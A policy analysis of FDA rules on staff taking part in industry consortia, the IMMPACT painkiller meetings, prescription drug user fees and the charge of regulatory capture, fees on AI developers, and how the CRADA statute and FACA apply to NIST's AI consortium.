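Under *§ 10.95*, as reproduced by LegalFix, a private group that wants an FDA employee's official participation must ask in writing. If the agency agrees, the commissioner or a center director must state in a letter whether the employee will be a voting or nonvoting liaison, and that the employee's participation does not mean the FDA agrees with the group's decisions. The drug center's manual has no equivalent provision on voting, but its ban on financial and legal decisions rules out many of the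 votes a consortium might hold.

An employee who takes part may not later serve as the "deciding official" if the standard comes before the FDA. The regulation defines that official as the person who signs the document ruling on the standard, so the employee could still advise the signer or write the first draft. The commissioner may waive this restriction, and the one on endorsement, by explaining in writing why the agency's direct involvement would serve the public interest.

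The private group must meet conditions too. It must base its work on sound science and design it to protect the public from unsafe or ineffective products. It may not design a standard for the economic benefit of any company or group. It must let interested people submit information and views "without the payment of fees" and consider what they submit. The group decides whether to hear them in person or in writing.

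The regulation requires the FDA to put the request, its reply and the background documents in a public file. It is the best answer to Throckmorton's argument because it expressly covers private groups that the agency did not start. Immergut's statement to CBS News did not mention the regulation.

### IMMPACT under these rules

If Dworkin and Turk proposed the same meetings to the drug center today, they would need an organization to convene them. Either of their universities would probably qualify, since the manual accepts academic institutions. The FDA would not need to have founded the group, because the manual is written for groups that outsiders run. Rappaport would not be able to join on his own authority. The head of his office and the center's director would have to consider, in writing, whether companies paying to meet with painkiller regulators created an appearance of a conflict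 of interest.

The manual would still allow a fee of $25,000 if it were directly related to the costs of the work. On Dworkin's figures, ten companies would have paid about $100,000 more than the most expensive meeting cost, and the professors would have had to justify the difference. It would be easy to justify paying an assistant to write up the meeting, but hard to justify supporting a young researcher on another project. But the manual sets no maximum fee, so a convener with high enough costs could charge $35,000 or more. It also doesn't specify which costs count or give the FDA a right to inspect the convener's accounts.

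Dworkin's remark about "impact on FDA thinking" would break the convener's promise if he had made it to a company, but he made it in an email to Turk, his fellow organizer. The promise covers written and oral promotion, and an email between two organizers is not promotion. The convener may also mention as a fact that the FDA takes part, so an invitation could list the officials expected to attend and give the price below their names. Most companies would understand that they were paying for access to those officials.

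The steering committee seats would be harder to defend. Under the manual, a liaison does not direct a consortium's internal operations. An FDA official could probably suggest topics for a meeting, but clearly could not help set the fee or approve the budget. The emails show that the two professors made the decisions about money, so the officials may have stayed within this limit even though it did not yet exist.

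Officials could still write papers with company employees, as long as the FDA cleared the papers first, and they could also discuss enriched enrollment. The manual describes precompetitive work as work that gives no participant a greater advantage than another. A trial design that makes every opioid look better meets that test, which doesn't consider the patients who might be worse off. The older regulation offers a better safeguard because it requires a standard to protect the public from ineffective products, but someone at the FDA would have to be willing to say that this design failed that requirement.

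Both sets of rules would still allow closed meetings. The manual requires a convener to publish outcomes and post updates, and IMMPACT was already publishing its recommendations and posting presentations. The manual does not require a list of who attended or what they paid. If the older regulation applied, a doctor worried about addiction could have sent in objections for free, and the group would have had to consider them, but the doctor could not have insisted on a seat at the meetings.

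Neither rule would clearly have kept Rappaport from reviewing painkillers. If a company had tested a new opioid using enriched enrollment, its application would rely on a method that IMMPACT had discussed, but it would concern the company's own drug, so the center might decide that it was not "directly related" to the consortium's work. The older regulation would have stopped him only from signing the FDA's decision on the method itself, unless the commissioner waived this restriction.

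The officials' later consulting work would not have violated the manual either. The convener has to understand the rules on future employment, but those rules are set outside the manual and mostly restrict what officials do while looking for a job and whom they may lobby afterwards.

The FDA would also have trouble finding out that a convener had broken its promises. It relies largely on liaisons to report violations, and a liaison sees the meetings but not the organizers' correspondence. The public learned about IMMPACT's finances because one of the organizers worked at a state university that had to answer a records request. Many nonprofit conveners don't have to answer such requests. If the FDA did discover a violation, the only penalty in the manual would be to withdraw FDA staff.

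## Drug company fees and the charge of regulatory capture

The companies' fees for the painkiller meetings went to two professors' research accounts. Drug companies pay far more to the FDA itself. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), the agency expects to collect $1.64 billion from them in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). These user fees are compulsory and public, and no official personally receives any of the money. But the fees pay for most of the work of reviewing new drugs, and the industry negotiates with the FDA over what the agency will do in return.

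### Who pays, and how much

A company that asks the FDA to approve a new drug pays an application fee. For fiscal 2027 the fee is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The full fee is down slightly from $4,682,003 in 2026. Companies also pay an annual program fee, now $416,857, for each prescription product they sell. Each strength counts as a separate product, up to five per approved application, so a company selling a pill in three strengths owes about $1.25 million a year. Program fees bring in about 80 percent of the fee revenue.

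Some applicants pay less or nothing. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application. A drug for a rare disease is exempt from the application fee unless the company also wants approval for a more common condition.

The company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. If the company applies again for the same product, it normally owes no second fee. Once a drug is approved, the company owes an annual fee for it, but this adds little to the agency's income. Congress sets the total fee revenue for the first year of each five-year period, a formula adjusts that total for inflation and workload, and the FDA sets the fees to reach it. Another product on the market therefore mostly lowers the fee slightly for everyone else.

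The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, therefore has good grounds for arguing in *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) that the fees don't guarantee approval of any specific drug. It is harder to determine whether an agency that depends on the fees becomes more accommodating in general.

In fiscal 1993 the fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the prescription drug program. By fiscal 2023 they covered 75 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the FDA's human drugs program $2.498 billion, of which $1.813 billion, or 73 percent, comes from fees. (This figure includes the separate fees that makers of generic drugs pay.)

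Congress intended the fees to supplement its own funding. The FDA may collect them only if appropriations for drug review stay above a benchmark that rises with inflation. Even so, fees for the human drugs program rose by more than $500 million between fiscal 2021 and 2026, while appropriations fell from $689 million to $685 million.

### The deadlines

In return for the money, the FDA promises to decide faster. It aims to finish nine out of ten reviews on time, and turning a drug down counts as finishing. Drugs that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments get a priority review of six months, and most others get ten months. For entirely new drugs, the FDA now counts these months from the end of a 60-day initial check, so companies wait about eight or twelve months.

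The business case for this arrangement is that Americans get new drugs sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) points out that the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug when Congress passed the law. The median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. About 70 percent of new medicines used to reach patients abroad first, and about 70 percent now reach Americans first. The Chamber calls this a "direct result" of the fees and the rules that came with them. A before-and-after comparison can't show that by itself, but few critics dispute that the fees made reviews faster.

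### The bargain every five years

The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate a written agreement on the agency's goals. The FDA also has to consult patients, consumer groups and academics, who can comment but are not parties to the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. Congress often treats the renewal as a bill it has to pass, because so much of the FDA's budget depends on it.

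The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Negotiations for the next period, PDUFA VIII, had ended by May 2026. The FDA published the proposed agreement on August 14 and took comments until October 16, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The final version must reach Congress by January 15, 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a top FDA official said after the midterm elections that the results were unlikely to affect the renewal.

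The companies did not get everything they might have wanted. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, only companies based in the United States could still get the small business waiver. A company that got a free review for a rare disease would owe half the normal fee when it first sought approval for a common one. The FDA had proposed limiting the waiver and closing what it called fee loopholes. The proposal would also halve the application fee if the company had run an early trial in the United States. That discount is industrial policy and has little to do with the cost of reviewing a drug.

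The base revenue would fall by about $48 million, mainly because of savings on administration. In July 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary had already suggested lower fees, RAPS reported. An agency that asks an industry for less money does not look willing to do anything to get more, but it may need the remaining money just as badly.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The best-known evidence against the deadlines comes from Daniel Carpenter, who later helped write the strict definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times since the law took effect.

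Fourteen percent of the 97 drugs the FDA approved close to the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. In all, 21 drugs were withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label, and the agency had approved 14 of them close to the deadline.

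FDA officials disputed the study, chiefly over the accuracy of its data. There were so few bad outcomes that small errors matter a great deal. If four of those 14 drugs belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from 14 versus 3 percent to 11 versus 5 percent. Carpenter himself said nobody could point to a single drug and claim that two more months would have made the difference.

Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using a longer sample of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first checked whether the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions by estimating, for each month of a review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in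 the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen about twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

The team then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after the FDA approved them. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety and 3.3 times the odds of getting a new black box warning. They also drew more safety alerts. They were somewhat more likely to have a dosage form discontinued, but that difference could have been due to chance.

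The hard cases may take longest. If reviewers approve the obviously safe drugs early, the doubtful ones will pile up near the deadline, and they would have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with others that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before there were any deadlines, and got similar results. This weakens the objection, but no adjustment can capture everything a reviewer knew about a drug.

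Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that deadlines may do harm by weakening the last stage of a review, when reviewers should be settling the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks. If so, the FDA may have approved the right drugs but told doctors too little about them.

Neither study compares an FDA funded by industry with one funded by taxes. Both are about deadlines, which Congress could also impose on an agency that took no industry money. But Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA works to meet its deadlines because of the fees, which pay its staff and which it could lose if it kept missing deadlines.

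### Withdrawals, benefits and weaker evidence

Economists who looked at the whole period reached a more favorable view. In a 2005 study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Ernst Berndt and three colleagues compared drugs approved before the law with those approved in its first ten years. Approval times had fallen much more than they would have under the earlier trend. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

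This evidence is reassuring but limited. Withdrawals are so rare that a study can easily miss a real change in their rate, and counting them leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings. There had also been less time for problems with newer drugs to emerge.

Berndt's and Carpenter's results are compatible. The fees brought the FDA more reviewers as well as deadlines. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. More reviewers could have improved most decisions while the rush before deadlines made some worse, leaving the overall withdrawal rate about the same.

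In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Tomas Philipson, Berndt and two other economists tried to weigh the benefits of faster approval under the fee laws against the harms. They estimated economic gains equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the losses from drugs that were later withdrawn was 56,000 years of life, well below the estimated gains.

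The benefit figure is an economic estimate converted into years of life, not a count of patients who lived longer, and it depends on assumptions about how much drugs are worth to the people who take them. The limit on harm covers only withdrawn drugs. Even if both figures are right, they show the value of faster reviews, not of having companies fund them, because taxes could have paid for the same reviewers.

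Jonathan Darrow and his Harvard colleagues Avorn and Kesselheim focused more on the quality of the evidence behind approvals. Their 2020 review in *JAMA* covered drug approvals from 1983 to 2018. The share of new drugs supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main studies meant to show that a drug works, fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent two decades later. The FDA's review times became much shorter, but the time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years.

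The fall from 81 to 53 percent is large, and it fits the idea that the FDA has become easier to satisfy. But over the same years Congress created several programs to speed up important drugs, and companies developed more treatments for rare diseases, for which a second large trial may be impossible. The typical number of patients studied for each drug hardly changed. The review documents a lower standard on one measure, but it can't separate the effect of the fees from that of other changes in the same period.

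### Does this amount to capture?

The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's own test. The industry bargained for speed, but so did patients, and Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines were meant to benefit people with serious diseases as well as drug companies. They also suspect that hurried approvals may have hurt the companies, since having to withdraw a drug is a disaster for its maker.

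Unlike the banks that the Office of Thrift Supervision courted in Kwak's account, a drug company that dislikes a reviewer can't choose another agency or withhold its payment.

The remaining charge is that companies influence the agency's priorities. Every five years, FDA managers agree on performance goals with the companies, and almost everything they can measure concerns speed and access to officials. A missed deadline appears in a report within a year, while a poor decision may take a decade to come to light, if it ever does. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which the regulation is still worth having, but even that judgment rests more on incentives than on a proven effect of the fees.

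The talks also cover how closely the FDA will monitor drugs once they are on the market. In December 2025 the companies made a counterproposal to the agency's plans for safety monitoring, according to the list of meetings in the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Part of the dispute was about money for Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records for side effects. Companies may have good reasons to question Sentinel's cost, but they also have an obvious interest in how well it works.

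### Why fees make consortia more worrying

A drug company may deal with the FDA in three ways at once. Its fees help pay for the agency's reviewers, its trade association negotiates the reviewers' goals, and its scientists work beside FDA staff in a consortium. Each arrangement has its own rules, but hardly any address the combination.

The overlap of people is clearest in the negotiations. The FDA's (2026) minutes of a March 24 finance meeting list eight agency officials and seven industry representatives. Three of the seven worked for drug companies, one each at Vertex, Bayer and Alkermes. The other four came from BIO, PhRMA (the main association of brand-name drug makers) or PhRMA's law firm.

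Section 208 doesn't apply to these fees, because an FDA scientist has no personal financial interest in the agency's fee income and the law does not treat the agency's budget as hers. Under the drug center's manual, a liaison stays out of a consortium's finances, but the fees that the consortium's members pay the FDA may cover part of her salary. She is unlikely to think about this while arguing over a kidney test, but her managers have more reason to, because they have to renew the fees every five years.

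The fee system offers some protection because many companies pay and the law fixes the total, so no single company can threaten the FDA's budget. But a consortium often includes the same large companies that dominate the trade associations. If they all want the FDA to accept a new test, the companies seeking its acceptance also provide a large part of its funding.

### Do the fee agreements pay for consortium work?

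The drug fee agreements don't appear to oblige the FDA to join any particular consortium, but they increasingly cover the science that consortia produce. The agreement for 2018 to 2022, for example, committed the agency to build up its staff for biomarker qualification, the procedure through which the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium won acceptance of its kidney tests.

The FDA's biomarker qualification program is still short of money. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports that it has no dedicated funding, and that only 11 biomarkers had qualified by January 2026, eight of them through an older procedure, with 63 projects in development. The FDA aims to review a complete final package within ten months, but one AI system for reading liver biopsies took five years to complete the whole process. In December 2025 agency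 staff said that reviews stall when needed experts in other divisions aren't available.

Patient advocates, researchers and a member of Congress who helped write the program's law wanted the next fee agreement to fund it. By January 8, 2026, FDA and industry negotiators had agreed on draft language about such tools. Akin Gump's summary of the published proposal lists a public meeting on these tools and up to ten workshops on rare diseases with companies, academics and patient advocates. The summary does not mention a duty to work with a consortium.

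Using drug company fees to fund biomarker review would probably speed up useful science. But companies would then be paying for the review of tests that their own consortium had developed, and they would expect deadlines in return. If reviewers rushed and accepted a bad safety test, it could do wider damage than a bad drug, because it could mislead the developers of every drug that relied on it.

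The device center has already gone further by committing device companies' fees to NEST. The companies' money went through the regulator to an organization that the same companies helped govern.

Staff losses push the FDA in the same direction. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center for many years, said that after the recent cuts, patient groups, professional groups and industry would have to lead biomarker development for the next few years. She added, correctly, that nothing requires the FDA to lead this work. But the agency still has to judge the results, and it needs scientists who understand the methods well enough to say no.

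### Open minutes and their limits

Congress has tried to make the fee negotiations less private. The FDA must hold a public meeting and invite comments before they begin, and consult patient and consumer groups regularly while they continue. It must also publish minutes that record the main proposals and disagreements, a level of detail that most negotiations between a regulator and its industry do not make public.

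Access to the FDA is also unequal. The FDA's website lists 57 meetings with industry between November 4, 2025 and January 8, 2026, divided among six groups on subjects such as finance and safety after approval. It lists three with everyone else in roughly the same period. The agenda of the steering committee with industry twice included a summary of what groups outside industry had said.

At a meeting in April 2026, consumer advocates heard an overview of an agreement that had already been proposed, and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). Their next meeting, in May, lasted half an hour and was held to confirm that the negotiations had ended (FDA, 2026). When the agency presented the proposal to the public that September, the agenda of the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations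 for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) listed trade association officials alongside the head of its Office of New Drugs in the session on reviews before approval.

The minutes can also lack detail. Pink Sheet noted that the January 8 minutes recorded an agreement on biomarker language without giving specifics.

### Paying with taxes instead

Some critics would rather have taxpayers fund drug review. In fiscal 2026 this would have required another $1.8 billion for the human drugs program, or a little over $5 for each person in the country. That seems a modest price for taking industry money out of the FDA's budget, since the public relies on the agency's judgment every time a doctor writes a prescription.

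Congress might not keep paying if appropriations replaced the fees. It cut the human drugs program's appropriation from $761 million in fiscal 2023 to $685 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $632 million in 2027. An FDA that depended entirely on appropriations might go back to the slow reviews of the 1980s, or lose staff whenever Congress wanted to save money. Companies would also keep their other means of influence, including lobbying the legislators who set the budget.

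A compromise would be to keep the fees but send them to the Treasury, leaving Congress to decide how much the FDA gets. Representative Maurice Hinchey of New York proposed this in the 2000s. Companies would still bear the cost of reviews, but they would no longer have a claim to negotiate over how the agency does them. The risk, again, is that Congress would spend the money on something else.

It may be easier to loosen the connection between fees and deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter said Congress should rely less on deadlines. Under the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, the FDA could extend a review deadline once at its own discretion. Using the extension for difficult drugs might relieve some of the pressure Carpenter measured, but managers who want good performance figures could discourage reviewers from asking for it. Congress could also keep the fees but set the goals itself, after consulting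 companies and patients on the same terms.

### Charging AI developers

AI developers pay no equivalent of the $4.6 million application fee, because no American agency decides whether they may release a model. The closest enacted equivalent is in New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. As amended in 2026, the act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the department charge large developers for the office's running costs. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers through similar charges.

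The New York charge on developers avoids the most troubling part of the drug fees. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not wait for the office to approve a model, so they have no review deadline to bargain for. The law also does not have them negotiate the office's goals every five years.

Unlike the drug fees, the office's budget will come from a small number of companies, which is a weakness. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget, and a complaint from any of them about the office's spending would be hard to ignore. The office will also need to hire people who understand advanced models, and many of them work for those same companies.

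California considered a similar fee. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees, including one for filing a safety certification. Legislators removed the division from the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The European Union charges the largest online platforms and search engines an annual supervision fee, capped at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes no such fee on developers of general-purpose models. A cap based on income would keep the fee affordable, but the more useful lesson from the FDA is to set the amount by formula and keep the payers out of any talks about how quickly or thoroughly the regulator works. This would matter even more if an AI regulator later gained the power to approve models, since developers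 would then want the same promise of speed that drug companies got in 1992. A public fee would at least let the government choose the examiner, instead of letting a company hire its own auditor.

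## The AI consortium run by the US standards agency

NIST set up its own AI consortium in 2023, whereas the FDA's drug center sends advisers only to consortia run by nonprofits outside the government. NIST chooses the members, writes the contract they sign and decides what they work on. It can't license or ban an AI model, so companies have less to gain from its favor than drug companies have from the FDA's. But unlike the FDA with most drug consortia, NIST can't argue that somebody else runs the group and FACA therefore doesn't apply.

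### From AI safety to AI adoption

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium three days after President Joe Biden's October 30, 2023, executive order on AI. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine tasks, including developing benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. By mid-January 2024 the agency had received more than 600 letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium began with about 200 members and grew to about 280.

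On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed its AI consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI systems. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

NIST also changed the list of expertise it wants from members. In 2023 the list included AI safety, fairness and red-teaming. By October 2026 NIST had dropped all three, added security vulnerabilities, and replaced "AI" in most entries with "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI in general. The work may have changed less than the wording, because NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, and two other groups deal with risks and weaknesses of AI systems.

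The member list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has about 190 names, well short of 280. NIST does not explain the gap, but existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements, and some may not have done so. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, along with groups that test models for dangerous behavior, such as METR and Apollo Research. It also includes banks, universities, law firms, trade associations and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Merck and SRI International, which took part in the drug consortium on kidney tests, are also members.

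To join, an organization sends NIST a letter describing its expertise and what it would contribute. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes to complete. The agency reviews letters roughly twice a year, screens applicants under internal procedures, and accepts complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Foreign organizations may join, but individuals may not.

Taking applicants in the order they apply makes it harder to favor particular companies, but it does not balance the membership, which FACA would require for an advisory committee. If forty software companies apply before one consumer group, NIST has no reason under its stated procedure to hold a place for the consumer group.

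The consortium's current activity is unclear. In July 2026, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that little had been happening. At the end of September, NIST's *ITL Super Intelligence Engagement* listed recent events on subjects such as AI incidents and data center security, but no consortium meeting. FedScoop reported in May that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

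In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent and provide a hub" for interested parties. It repeated the promise on the consortium's main web page under the new name. But the current application page omits the words "open and transparent" from the same sentence, and NIST offers the complete list of activities only to members.

### What a CRADA allows

Most members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside parties. NIST may use a different agreement for organizations that can't legally sign one. Congress created the CRADA in 1986, and its rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

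Once an agency permits the director of its laboratory to make such agreements, the director may sign them with companies, universities, foundations, other nonprofits, and state or local governments. The director must give special consideration to small businesses and consortia that include them, and must prefer businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products mainly there. The head of the agency can reserve a 30-day period to reject an agreement or demand changes.

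The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not give its partners money. The partners may contribute the same things, as well as money. The laboratory may use that money to hire people for the project, and these employees do not count toward the agency's staffing limits.

If an AI developer gave NIST $600,000 for research on testing methods, NIST could hire three researchers for a year. The developer would then be paying the people who design tests for its own models. The statute sets no limit on such payments. It also has no equivalent of the requirement in the FDA's 2007 partnership law that partners taking industry money must promise that funders will not influence the results.

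A member could also profit if NIST favored a testing method that the member had helped invent, much as drug companies could profit from patents on their safety tests. Members may keep the rights to anything their employees invent alone. If NIST staff help with an invention, NIST must offer the member an exclusive license in an agreed field, or divide such rights among several members. The government normally keeps a free license for itself.

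The confidentiality rules depend on where the information came from. NIST may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from a partner, and the statute sets no end date for this protection. The laboratory's director may withhold research results that would have been confidential if a company had supplied them. This protection can last up to five years and can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

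Since 2021 an agency has been able to authorize up to 30 years of protection for results that may need it to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. A test that everyone is supposed to use would be unlikely to qualify. But even with five years of protection, NIST could keep a finding from December 2026 confidential until December 2031, long after developers had replaced the models it concerned. The director doesn't have to withhold anything, so confidentiality depends largely on what NIST agrees to in each contract.

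The statute leaves employees' conflicts of interest mostly to the agencies. An agency that uses CRADAs must check that its standards of conduct cover the situations likely to arise, including a current or former employee negotiating an agreement or a patent license with the agency. If it can't resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose changes to Congress. Under the statute, a laboratory may also let employees help commercialize their own inventions, as far as its conduct rules permit.

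Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, still applies. A NIST engineer who owned a large amount of Nvidia stock would have to stay out of consortium work that directly and predictably affected the company's finances. Such an effect will often be hard to show for a general method of testing models, which might affect hundreds of companies slightly.

The problem of board seats hardly arises in the consortium, because a NIST employee who leads a task group is doing her government job and does not become a director of a separate organization. The Justice Department's 1998 opinion on standards boards would matter only if she also joined the board of a private body that received the group's drafts.

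### Terms of membership

NIST gives qualifying applicants the template for the consortium's agreement. The consortium's founding notice, application page and FAQs mention no membership fee, no conflict-of-interest rule for members and no position on the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In these documents, NIST asks members for expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure and meeting space. The agreement might include a fee, since the statute would allow one.

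The agreement must name everyone from a member organization who takes part, even informally or briefly. A new person cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. NIST therefore has a record of the people involved, which the FDA's drug center does not require from a convener. NIST's public list, however, names only their organizations.

The 2026 amendment also limits what members may say in public. A member may say that it is working with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI. The approved wording also includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product, and a reference to two official notices. Members may share NIST's own announcements on social media, but NIST tells them to make no other public statements about the consortium and says it will take "appropriate action" against those who do.

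Members who want to publish an opinion piece are to send NIST the draft. The consortium's staff then work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear the request". The FAQs do not specify which subjects this requirement covers. Presumably it applies to pieces about the consortium, since NIST is unlikely to expect to clear everything that Microsoft or a university publishes about AI.

NIST has a good reason to control some of what members say. Otherwise, a start-up that paid nothing and attended one meeting might advertise its product as approved by the government. For the same reason, the FDA's drug center makes conveners promise not to imply that the agency endorses them. But NIST's rule is broader than the FDA's ban on misleading claims, because it forbids almost every claim, including accurate criticism.

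For example, a nonprofit member might conclude that a task group was ignoring a common way for models to cheat on tests. It could presumably still publish its own research on cheating, but it would apparently need clearance from NIST, the agency it was criticizing, to write in a newspaper that the group had refused to discuss the problem. The rule is especially harmful because NIST has published so little about the consortium's work.

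Outsiders can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers NIST but not most private organizations that run consortia. This is an advantage of having an agency run the group, though NIST can withhold some records under the CRADA statute.

### Could FACA apply to the consortium?

No court appears to have ruled on this, so the answer below is a prediction based on cases about other groups. *Federal Advisory Committees*, a summary by NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, describes the law as covering groups that an agency established, or manages and controls, to obtain "group advice".

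If NIST argued that it did not establish the consortium, it would almost certainly lose that argument, because it announced in 2023 that it was establishing it. The federal regulations on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), available on eCFR, exempt groups that non-federal bodies created and that the executive branch does not manage or control. NIST's consortium meets neither condition. The exemption for committees made up entirely of federal employees does not apply either, since nearly all the members are private. The case would depend on whether NIST wanted the members' collective advice.

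NIST's best argument is that the consortium's members do research. In *Sofamor Danek Group v. Gaus* (1995), Judge Judith Rogers called a panel on back pain "operational" because it developed guidelines for doctors and did not advise officials. Much of the consortium's planned work, such as writing templates for developers, is operational in the same sense.

But that ruling relied on Congress's statement of the panel's purpose, whereas NIST created the consortium itself, citing general laws on research, standards and AI. Officials also had no power to change or reject the back pain guideline, while NIST can change the consortium's activities to suit government priorities. If NIST staff listen to the members and then decide what a document will say, the members look more like advisers than authors.

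A CRADA would not settle the matter. In the food safety case, the D.C. Circuit pointed to the procurement rules that bind contractors. Signing a CRADA doesn't bring the consortium's members under those rules, because the CRADA statute expressly excludes procurement contracts from its definition of the term.

NIST might instead argue that members meet to "exchange facts or information" or that each gives only individual advice, since the regulations exempt both kinds of group. In the Environmental Defense Fund's case against the Climate Working Group, the court rejected the first argument, declaring that the group had given advice, not merely exchanged information. The information-exchange argument would also be weak for most of NIST's task groups, since they will produce drafts, templates or tools.

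NIST could also point out that it has other bodies to advise it. Rogers gave some weight to the fact that Congress had created a separate advisory council alongside the back pain panel. Arizona State University's list *Fed Gov Agencies Advisory Committees* (2025) includes the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee among NIST's committees. NIST also set up a FACA committee on the smart electricity grid, whose duties were "solely advisory". In 2012, that committee commented on the business plans of a separate standards panel. Such committees make it more plausible that the consortium has a different purpose, but they don't prevent a task group from giving advice too.

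### The six task groups

FACA also covers subgroups, so a court could decide that one task group is an advisory committee without deciding that the whole consortium is one.

The group on AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods comes closest to giving NIST collective advice. Its members are supposed to identify and prioritize the gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluating AI. NIST does this kind of research, so a ranked list of what the field needs could easily serve as advice on NIST's own program. If thirty organizations agreed that testing AI agents was more urgent than testing chatbots, and NIST reassigned staff to match, a court could reasonably find that the agency had received collective advice from a group it founded. NIST would have to show that the list was meant for all researchers and that the agency used it only as any other reader might.

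The Chemical and Biological Security group is meant to share insights on measuring and evaluating AI in those fields. This description fits the exemption for exchanging information better than any other. The group would come closer to an advisory committee if its members agreed on which tests the government should run for whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Publishing everything the group said could be dangerous, but FACA allows agencies to close meetings on some sensitive subjects.

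The government is also the intended user of work by the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group. The group is to work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and attacks on models. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use large language models with confidence. The search for technical solutions is research, but a challenger could argue that the members were also telling the government how to use the technology. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office includes IARPA, can exempt a committee that the office established or utilized if national security requires it.

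The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group is to help develop a tool kit for NIST's program on assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Although the agency will use the tool kit, it is easier to defend as joint research than a list of priorities would be. That defense might be weaker if members also recommended which risks the program should study.

The Zero Draft group most closely resembles the back pain panel. It works on early drafts of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems, and NIST will submit those drafts to private standards bodies. Federal agencies may later use the finished standards, and a 1995 law encourages them to do so, but Rogers held that "subsequent and optional use" by the government does not make a group advisory. A challenger would have a stronger argument about who controls the drafts. If members agree on comments together and send them to NIST staff, who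 then rewrite the text, those comments are harder to distinguish from advice to the agency.

FACA is least likely to cover the Documentation Cards group, which will produce templates for describing AI datasets, models and tests. Developers can use the templates without any government decision.

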